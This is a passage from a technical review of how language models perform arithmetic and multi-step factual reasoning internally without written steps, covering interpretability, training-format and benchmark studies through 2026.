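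Whether to call any of this a shortcut depends on when it fails. The method traced in Claude differs from the one taught in schools, but it would add two-digit numbers correctly every time if its estimate of the sum were always close enough. It would not work in the same form for ten-digit numbers, because the model would have to estimate a sum in the billions to within 5.

A model can avoid this by estimating only the carry into each column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B, which they gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential, Φ, by adding the column sums to the right of a digit, with each divided by a higher power of ten:

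Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error. An error of 0.05 doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but it can change the carry from 0 to 1 when Φ is 0.98. As this predicts, mistakes were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number, and the wrong digits were typically off by one. This looks more like a general procedure carried out imprecisely than a collection of unrelated rules. However, much of the evidence comes from mapping internal values and training classifiers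 to read them, which can show that information is present without showing how the model uses it.

### What unseen ranges could settle

Neither high accuracy on familiar sums nor occasional errors are enough to tell which of these accounts is correct. Larger numbers are an imperfect test too, because a model such as Llama 3 splits numbers above 999 into more than one token. The model then has to coordinate several outputs, and it could fail at that even if it had a general method for adding smaller numbers.

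A better test leaves a block of problems out of training and checks whether the model can solve them. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on addition in base 9. The model failed within the block, usually when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place. This suggests that it relied on similar training examples. But the result shows only what the model learned from fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task, and it may add differently in base 10.

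Leaving a small block of sums out of training also doesn't distinguish the clock from a set of broad rules, because a rule such as "even plus odd is odd" applies inside the block too. The missing examples have to be the ones that a particular rule needs. For instance, the training data could leave out every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A model that stores a separate entry for each pair of last digits would have no entry for this pair, while a model that has learned to add angles could still get the last digit, 5, because it would know the positions of 6 and 9 from other sums.

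Researchers could test for rules about ranges by removing all addition problems with answers between 150 and 180 from the training data, while keeping those numbers in other tasks so that the model still learns to write them. Answers with the right last digit but the wrong size would suggest that the model lacks a rule for that range. Such tests require control over the training data, because large collections of web text probably already contain most sums of two-digit numbers.

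Changing the symbols is a less informative test. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models failed systematically when the digits were rearranged or replaced with new symbols, but even a model with a perfect clock would give wrong answers if it did not know where the new symbols belonged on it.

A language model may add numbers of different lengths in different ways. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a single formula for how accuracy falls with length fitted two models' results on addition but not those of Gemini Pro, whose errors varied erratically. When the prompt made the models split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted all three. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro had been using different algorithms for different lengths. If so, a method found by studying two-digit sums may not be the one the same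 model uses for longer numbers.

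## Why the middle digits of a product are hard to learn, and what makes them learnable

Transformers learn the first and last digits of a product well before the middle ones, and some never learn the middle ones at all. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by comparing a small network that fails with one of the same design that succeeds. Both had two layers and four attention heads and started from random parameters. The training set contained 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The networks read and wrote every number from the units digit upwards, so 8,331 appeared as 1338.

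The failing network trained on questions and answers alone and got fewer than 1% of new products entirely right. It quickly learned the units, tens and highest digit, and later learned the hundreds. It never mastered the four digits from the thousands to the millions, even after 60 passes through the data.

Exact-match accuracy and per-digit accuracy can differ greatly for such a network. Suppose a model always gets four of the eight digits right and guesses the other four at random. Its per-digit accuracy is (4 + 4 × 0.1)/8 = 55%, but it gets all eight digits right only 0.1⁴ = 0.01% of the time.

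The network's actual per-digit accuracy was about 81%. If it always got the four outer digits right, it must have averaged about 62% on the middle four, so it had learned something about them too. Its errors in those four digits can't have been both independent and equally common, because then it would have gotten about 15% of whole products right.

### What a middle digit needs

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Column k of the product then works as follows:

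- sₖ is the sum of all digit products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k.
- tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right.
- The digit to write is the last digit of tₖ.
- The new carry, rₖ, is tₖ/10 rounded down.

The running sum, tₖ, determines both the digit and the carry, so a network that has tₖ needs nothing else from the lower columns. The table shows the steps for 7,312 × 4,905 = 35,865,360. Its last column gives the number of digit products that can affect each digit, either directly or through a carry.

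| Digit of the product | Digit products in its column | Running sum | Digit | Digit products that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 1×5, 2×0 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 3×5, 1×0, 2×9 | 33 + 0 = 33 | 3 | 6 |
| Thousands | 7×5, 3×0, 1×9, 2×4 | 52 + 3 = 55 | 5 | 10 |
| Ten thousands | 7×0, 3×9, 1×4 | 31 + 5 = 36 | 6 | 13 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×9, 3×4 | 75 + 3 = 78 | 8 | 15 |
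| Millions | 7×4 | 28 + 7 = 35 | 5 | 16 |
| Ten millions | none | 3 | 3 | 16 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to these long-range dependencies. But the number of digit products involved can't explain it alone, because the highest digit depends on all 16 and the network learned it early. Most of the 16 hardly ever change the highest digit, since the leading digits of the factors nearly determine it. A middle digit depends on many digit products, and most of them can easily change it. For example, 7,312 × 4,905 = 35,865,360, while 7,322 × 4,905 = 35,914,410. Raising the tens digit of the first factor by one changes five digits of the product, from the tens to the hundred thousands, and leaves the top two and the last one unchanged.

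In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) find that the middle bits of a product of binary numbers are especially sensitive, meaning that flipping any one of many input bits would change them. They cite a result by Hahn and Rofin that a transformer can represent a very sensitive function of a long input only with finely tuned parameters, where a slight change raises the loss sharply. Training rarely finds such settings, which helps explain why the middle bits are hard to learn.

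Amiri and colleagues also study an idealised transformer in which each attention head looks at a single token. They prove that, to get the middle bit of a product right, it needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the factors. Addition has no such requirement. The proof covers only how the number of steps grows, so it does not establish that four digits are too many for a real network.

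### Removing the written steps a few at a time

The successful network learned by a method from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). For 12 × 34, a network first learns to write the steps 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. Training then deletes tokens from the start of the steps at a steady rate until only the question and the answer remain. At each stage, the network has to do only slightly more of the work internally.

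With this training, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, got 99% of products of two nine-digit numbers right without writing out any steps. With ordinary training, it got 29% right for four-digit numbers and none for nine-digit numbers. Even with this training, the model could not absorb all the steps for 11-digit numbers.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network with written steps that included running totals, and removed eight tokens of those steps after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right. It had the same design and training questions as the network that failed, so a lack of capacity cannot explain that failure.

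They then examined how the successful network finds a digit. The hundreds digit of 7,312 × 4,905 depends on the products 3×5, 1×0 and 2×9. At the position of the 5, attention in the first layer gathers information about the 3 and the 5, and the network stores it there. At the position of the 9, it does the same for the other two pairs. When the network produces the hundreds digit, attention in the second layer retrieves this information from both positions. The University of Chicago's news article about the study, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, compares this to a filing system.

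An attention head only averages the information it gathers, so its output identifies a pair of digits but is not yet their product. Another part of the network has to multiply them, and Bai and colleagues describe that part less fully. They tested their overall account by changing one input digit at a time. In the successful network, the scores for each output digit responded to the input digits that matter, while in the failing network the scores for the middle digits did not respond to all of them. A linear formula could also estimate the running sum much more accurately from the successful network's internal values than from the failing network's. These tests are good evidence that the successful network uses the right inputs, but weaker evidence for exactly how it computes the answer from them, because Bai and colleagues did not replace the stored values to see whether the answer changed.

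The perfect score also comes from a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed written steps from a simpler task, which was to keep a count through 25 inputs. Accuracy on tests from a different distribution fell as they removed more steps. The multiplication network may likewise have a method that works only for products like those in its training set.

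### Adding a loss for the running sum

If the failing network lacks the running sum, training can ask for it directly. Bai and colleagues attached a linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At every output position, the formula produces an estimate zₖ of the running sum tₖ, and training minimises

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (zₖ − tₖ)²,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With this change the two-layer network reached 99% exact-match accuracy without ever seeing written steps. It still learned the units, tens and highest digit first, then most of the others, and the hundred thousands last.

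The added loss is a large hint. When the thousands digit is 5, it gives the network the number 55, and only the last step remains. The experiment confirms that two layers are enough to compute the running sum and that gradient descent can find a way to do so once the loss rewards it, but because of the hint, it does not show that a network can discover the running sum on its own.

Once the network got the outer digits right, nearly all of the remaining training signal came from the middle ones. It still made no progress on them, so gradient starvation was not the obstacle here.

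A simpler problem shows how a large error can fail to guide training. A network must determine whether k particular bits contain an odd number of 1s, without being told which bits count. A rule that misses even one of those bits does no better than guessing, so training gets almost no indication that it has found some of the right ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, build on a proof that gradient-based training with limited precision cannot learn this task directly from a feasible number of examples. They prove that a transformer can learn to answer directly if training starts with written steps and removes them in stages. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for one layer.

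Both proofs concern simplified transformers, and the middle digits of a product are a less extreme case. A network that gets them right 62% of the time has found some useful partial rules. But it may then be in the same position, with no small improvement that leads towards the full sum.

### Direct training in other formats

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies. The University of Chicago article goes further, saying that a model gets stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". A 12-layer network failed in the same way, but their paper cites a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit factors.

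Changing the format can also make direct training work. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They padded shorter numbers with zeros, so that each place value always appeared at the same position, and reversed the answer so that the units came first. Satariyan and colleagues instead put a space token between neighbouring digits and kept the highest digit first. The table shows exact-match accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers for these networks, all trained without written steps.

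| Study | Training examples | Format | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 80,800 | Units first | under 1% |
| Deng, Choi and Shieber | 808,000 | Units first | 29% |
| Shen and colleagues | 300,000, mixed lengths | Highest digit first | 8% |
| Shen and colleagues | 300,000, mixed lengths | Answer reversed | 28% |
| Shen and colleagues | 300,000, mixed lengths | Padded | 73% |
| Shen and colleagues | 300,000, mixed lengths | Padded, answer reversed | 100% |
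| Satariyan and colleagues | 1 million | Padded, no spaces | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 1 million | Padded, with spaces | 89% |

The studies used different networks, so only comparisons within a study are safe. The four results from Shen and colleagues are the most useful because only the format differed among them. All four training sets included short, easy products, so easy examples were not enough on their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that padding lets the network use a single rule for short and long products, and so apply what it learns from the short ones to the long ones. In a version with factors of up to 15 digits, accuracy was at least 99% whenever both factors had 12 digits or fewer.

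The effect of the spaces is less certain. Without spaces, a transformer usually predicts each digit from a token that is itself a digit, so the list of numbers at that position has to both represent that digit and help predict the next one. At a space, there is no current digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it against others, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow. They ran the version without spaces only once, while three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%. Their training data also contained unusually many products with a lot of carries.

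They found that the successful network represents the carry as an angle on a ring, much as other models represent digits. To test whether the network uses this representation, they applied activation patching at the space before the thousands digit, copying activations from one problem to another. The paired problems had different carries into the thousands column but nearly always the same sum of digit products there. In up to 84% of cases, the thousands digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry. Because the column sums matched, the copied activations could equally have represented the running sum. Either way, the network had learned on its own the kind of intermediate value that Bai and colleagues had to supply. Its remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one.

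### Laying the digits out on a grid

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependency, and that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a line and processing them all at once. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits.

Wei therefore places the product of every pair of bits on a grid, with one row for each bit of the first number, one column for each bit of the second and empty rows below. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one cell down and one to the left, which eventually brings it to the row for its place value. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four 1s, and the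 first column changes like this, from the units down:

1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

The final column is 1001 in binary, which is 9.

A network with 321 parameters learned to predict one such step from a cell and its immediate neighbours. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then applied it repeatedly, rounding the values to whole numbers each time. It made no errors on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, in tests of 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Three kinds of transformer and two other networks received the same grid, and all failed beyond the training lengths. Wei reports that all five had predicted single steps perfectly. That is hard to believe of the network that processes each cell without seeing its neighbours. The transformers apparently learned an update that stopped working on larger grids.

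Much of the algorithm was in place before the small network was trained. The grid already contains every product of two bits, arranged so that simple moves bring together the ones that need to be added. Wei also gave the network an input that distinguishes odd values from even ones, and trained it on the correct next state of the whole grid, whereas Bai and colleagues' added loss supplied one number for each digit of the answer. Wei's network still had to learn a rule for moving values and carrying.

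This makes perfect accuracy on very long numbers less surprising. A cell in the first column can never exceed 3, because it receives a remainder, a carry and an incoming product of at most 1 each. The rule therefore has a limited number of cases, and longer numbers only repeat them. The figure of 321 parameters measures the difficulty of this rule, not the difficulty of discovering multiplication from questions and answers.

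The disagreement about dependency is partly about words. A middle digit depends on distant digits of the factors in any layout. In the grid, that influence travels one cell at a time, which took 4,106 steps for 4,096-bit numbers, whereas Bai and colleagues' network had two layers. Wei treats layout and architecture as a single choice and changed both, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the layout.

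Older work is better evidence that a network can learn multiplication by repeating a local operation. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, gave a network two binary numbers in a line and trained it only on final answers, without Wei's grid of products or correct intermediate states. The network applies the same small filters repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best version made no errors in tests on 2,000-bit numbers. However, the training moved from short numbers to long ones, and only a few of the 729 versions with different settings worked at 2,000 bits.

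Even networks like these can learn a shortcut. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger ones on decimal multiplication, starting in base 2 and moving through base 4 to base 10. One network got more than 99% of random 100-digit products right and could multiply 2 by 2, but it failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. The networks also failed when a carry had to pass through many columns, which almost never happens with random numbers. Wei's tests used random numbers too, but a long carry should be less of a risk there because it only repeats the same local step.

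### Capacity, training signal and representation

Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, so capacity is not the main obstacle for these products. More capacity may still make the solution easier to find. Deng, Choi and Shieber quote results for one family of models that answer directly, whose accuracy on these products was 80% with 100 million parameters, 90% with 500 million and 95% with 2 billion. The 11-digit result suggests that capacity could become a limit for longer factors.

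The training signal determines whether a network can improve gradually, so written steps help only if each one is small enough to learn. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that a small model asked for 983 × 43 correctly worked out 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, then gave their total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The addition step was too large because the format required the model to add as many as nine numbers at once, and its exact-match accuracy on such problems was 0%.

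Changing how numbers are written can make a step smaller without adding any information about the answer, as padding did for Shen and colleagues. But a tidier layout does not always help. When Price and colleagues aligned the two numbers vertically, their networks became better at addition but worse at multiplication. Whether a format makes a rule easy to learn depends on the operations the network can repeat or combine, so the layouts people use on paper are only a rough guide.

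The same two-layer design got the outer digits right and the middle digits wrong under one training method, and got every digit right under another. Errors in the middle digits are therefore weak evidence about what a network could learn.

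## Answering at once when the question needs several steps

Questions about ordinary facts can also require several steps, even if the answer is a single name. For example, to work out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, one first finds the year, 1984, and then the host of that year's Games, the United States. A model that writes out its reasoning can put "1984" into the text and use it from there, but a model that has to answer at once needs latent reasoning, which means doing both steps inside the network.

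The model could also answer correctly without working out the year. Johansson is American, and her name often appears near "United States" in text, so linking the two would be enough. The same link would give a wrong answer for an American born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul.

A model can have both a shortcut and a circuit that works through the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that Lindsey and colleagues found both two-step circuits and shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also cite work by Sohee Yang and colleagues in which memorised answers largely, but not fully, explained models' success on two-step questions.

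A test can exclude direct links by leaving out every question whose first and last items may have appeared together in the training data. The Johansson question would be left out. A 2024 test used this filter and also removed questions that a model could guess from only part of the question. The results depended heavily on the type of intermediate fact. The best models combined 80% of the pairs of facts when it was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Such a filter is never complete, because the training text is too large to search thoroughly for every way of stating a link.

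### Facts that no other text contains

Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of two facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, the training also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", both with a direct answer and with an answer that first named the spouse. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

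The models could recall each fact separately, and they did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they answered directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose output probabilities could be measured, the right city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts. Information passes through the layers once, from first to last, so if the network identifies the spouse, Hay, only in layer 20, it can no longer use a fact about Hay stored in layer 10. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so this cannot explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher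 ones. The model still failed, and it also failed when they added a loss that rewarded it for representing the spouse's name partway through the network.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, but neither case is strong evidence that a model can combine two facts from memory. When Russ and Showing appear in one document, training can link them directly. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both and doesn't have to recall either.

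The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the statement that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to recall that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It therefore combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it could recall both facts.

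Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence of latent two-step reasoning, because no text connects an invented person with Odersky. A surname doesn't reveal a favourite programming language, though it could sometimes hint at other facts. Virtanen, for example, is a common Finnish surname, and Finland was the country of birth in one of their examples. A more serious doubt is that the model may not have taken two steps, because learning the first fact may have tied the name directly to things the model already associated with Scala.

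They also suggest why two invented facts are harder to combine. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The model may represent the name differently in each role, so the result of the first step would be in the wrong form for the second. Writing the name down removes the difficulty because the model then reads it as an input. This doesn't explain why the model can combine two facts when only one of them is natural, which Balesni and colleagues leave open.

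### The identity bridge

If the problem is a mismatch between outputs and inputs, training might fix it directly. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on separate facts about abstract items. They then added what they call an identity bridge, a set of examples that map each intermediate item to itself, as if the training data included "Hay → Hay".

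In the simplest version of the task, each starting item has only one possible first step. Transformers of several modern designs got nearly all unseen two-step combinations right with the identity bridge and failed without it. When Lin, Chen and Xu kept the bridge's self-mapping examples for only some of the intermediate items, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

To find out how this works, they analysed a one-layer model that cannot take two steps. Each input token has a fixed list of scores, one for every possible answer. The model adds up the lists for the tokens in the question and chooses the answer with the highest total. In terms of the invented couple:

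- The word "spouse" raises the scores of all people, and "birth city" raises the scores of all cities.
- The fact about the marriage requires the list for "Russ" to favour Hay over other people.
- The fact about the birthplace requires the list for "Hay" to favour Showing over other cities.
- The identity bridge requires the list for "Hay" to favour Hay as well.

To answer the combined question, the list for "Russ" has to favour Showing, but no training example teaches this directly. The identity bridge makes the list for "Hay" favour both Hay and Showing, and gradient descent tends towards solutions in which different lists share the same patterns. Since the list for "Russ" already has to favour Hay, it comes to favour Showing too. For this model and the simplest version of the task, Lin, Chen and Xu prove that the right answer gets the highest score with the identity bridge, provided there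 are enough items, and that it doesn't without the bridge.

The model has then answered a new two-step question without identifying the spouse. It links the first item directly to the last, as with Johansson and the United States, but here the two never appeared together in training, so a filter that removes pairs found in the same text would not remove this pair.

The link becomes less useful when each item has several first steps. If the training data also covers Russ's employer and Russ's neighbour, "Russ" must be linked to three cities, and adding up lists cannot pick the one that goes with "spouse". As the number of first steps rose from one to nine, the accuracy of a standard GPT-2 fell along with the one-layer model's, which suggests that GPT-2 relied on a similar link. Starting training with smaller parameters, or penalising large ones, improved GPT-2's accuracy on the harder versions.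 It also moved GPT-2's internal values for the equivalent of "Russ's spouse" closer to those for "Hay", as one would expect from a network that finds the intermediate item.

Lin, Chen and Xu found signs of direct links in pretrained language models too. They fine-tuned the models on separate facts, then used prompts that left out the middle relation, such as one asking in which city a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. Even with this incomplete prompt, the right city had become much more probable for two-step questions that a model had learned to answer, but only slightly more probable for those it still got wrong. However, a model could produce the same pattern by interpreting the prompt as referring to the novel's author and then taking both steps.

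They propose that pretraining already gives models an identity bridge, because models learn to repeat text. But Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which can surely repeat the word "Hay", still could not combine two invented facts. So a missing identity bridge explains the failures of small networks trained from scratch better than it explains the failures Balesni and colleagues found.

### Practice at the second step

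Networks can also learn to combine facts from two-step examples in their training data. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained small transformers on separate facts together with many two-step questions. The networks first memorised the training data. Later they could answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Later still, they could also answer when the first fact had appeared only on its own, but they never learned to do so when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

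To test this requirement, Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in all the training questions but left them in the first. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts second, but answered the others as well as before. The requirement is not universal, because the networks with an identity bridge succeeded without training on any two-step questions. It could still matter for language models. If ordinary text uses countries as intermediate steps more often than it uses years, that might contribute to the gap between 80% and 5%, but this is only a guess.

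During the memorising phase, Ye and colleagues could already read the right intermediate item from the network's internal values in 92% of cases where the first fact came from the two-step training questions. But the network could not yet use that item to answer new two-step questions.

### Chaining the numbers

Longer arithmetic problems make it easier to tell a direct link from a step-by-step method. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

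a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b,

where the model has to give c at once. The training problems had one to five steps. All calculations kept only the remainder after division by 23, so every value was a number from 0 to 22. The test excluded problems that shared a sequence of two or more opening steps with a training problem, which prevented the model from recalling a stored result.

When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it was not trained on any with six or seven steps. Activation patching indicated that it stored each result at the end of the step and passed it on to the next step in deeper layers. The model could no longer solve the problems when Lin, Xie and colleagues restricted attention to the tokens of the current step, but accuracy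 recovered quickly once they let attention reach into the previous step. This is good evidence that the model did calculate step by step internally, although the fixed order made the task easier. The variable in each step always came from the step before, so the model never had to look up a name.

Lin, Xie and colleagues then shuffled the order of the steps and trained the model again. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. It was about the same whether a test problem listed its steps forwards, backwards or at random, but it depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable. The table shows this model's percentage accuracy on problems with their steps listed forwards.

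| Steps in the problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The example above subtracts no variable, so a model can find c without computing a or b by adding and subtracting the numbers directly: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The order of the steps doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. If the second step is b = 3 − a instead, the 6 and the 2 both change sign and the answer is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1. A model using this shortcut would have to keep track of which numbers are inside a subtracted variable.

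After the first step, a quarter of the steps subtracted a variable. About 32% of five-step problems therefore had no such step, and these account for roughly 29 percentage points of the model's overall accuracy. On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, its accuracy was about the 4% expected from guessing. Lin, Xie and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the shortcut instead of reasoning. That fits the longer problems, but its 83% accuracy on three-step problems with one subtracted variable is too high for a model that uses only the shortcut, so it had learned to handle a change of sign in short problems.

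The same weakness appeared in four large models from 2024. When GPT-4o had to answer three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% if two of the steps subtracted a variable. It scored above 30% even on nine-step problems in which no step subtracted a variable, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. A high average score could hide this weakness, as with the logic problems that BERT solved from surface cues.

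Training on more data can increase the number of steps a model can do without writing them out. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four steps. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

### Newer models and filler tokens

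Around the start of 2026, newer models did much better in tests. The questions linked unrelated facts through numbers, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A model is unlikely to have seen text linking Tesla with radon, and one that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score less than 5%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

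A direct link like the one the identity bridge produces probably doesn't explain these scores. Each number could lead to an element, a US state or the winner of one of several prizes in a given year, so the model would need a separate link for every continuation.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of all the necessary facts, and repeated both the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 got all the two-step and three-step questions right and more than 75% of the four-step ones. As in the experiments with invented facts, combining facts from the prompt was much easier than combining facts from memory.

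In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps. The harder of the two test questions that went with his prediction asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini scored 36% on a larger set of similar questions, so its result on this one may have been luck, or the question may have been easier than most.

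The scores of 60% and 34% might include some answers that Gemini 3 Pro reached by reasoning in text that the service did not return. Users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning, so the tests forced the start of its answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning would be hard to reconcile with the model's failure on four-step questions, which written reasoning should have made easy. The tests also limited the output to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference.

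The best scores also depended on putting filler tokens, which have no useful content, between the question and the answer. Here the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In the earlier *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on mathematics problems from 45% to 51% but did not help models released before 2024.

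Filler tokens add no information, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate. Because they are the same whatever the network has worked out, they can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, as a written step can. They should therefore help most with calculations that can be done in parallel.

Extra calculation may not fully explain why filler helps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, multi-step arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that helped most with no worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy with ten. In one multiplication experiment, filler still helped when the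 researchers prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention.

### GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, the number of steps a model could do when answering at once rose again. Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each prompt at least 20 times. The service reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. In four of the prompts, the model had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The city was always Belgrade, but the prompts differed in how they identified it. Its airport is named after Tesla, whose surname has five letters, so the answer was boron.

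| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city grew longer, which suggests that it didn't just skip the geography and guess Tesla because the airport was named after an inventor. With that shortcut, it would have done about equally well on all four prompts. Its 20% accuracy on the last prompt is weak evidence of a complete chain, since most surnames have four to nine letters and a guess would often be right. Subramani presents the test as informal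 and allows that Astra may have answered some questions without taking every step.

Broader measurements also found a large jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out steps. A model's time horizon is the time people need for questions that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes, and time horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour because the questions were too easy for Astra to allow a precise measurement. The earlier forecast had been 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra also did much better on tasks that require one step after another, including chains of look-ups.

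The cause of the jump is uncertain. Subramani suspects a looped, or recurrent, design, in which information passes through the same layers more than once. Such a network could find Hay in a late layer on the first pass and still use a fact stored in an early layer on the second. The order in which facts are stored would then no longer be a problem, but the failure of Balesni and colleagues' layer experiment suggests that order is not the only obstacle. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. Subramani also reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not recurrence, but finds this explanation unsatisfying because it lacks a mechanism.

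## Whether written reasoning carries out the steps it shows

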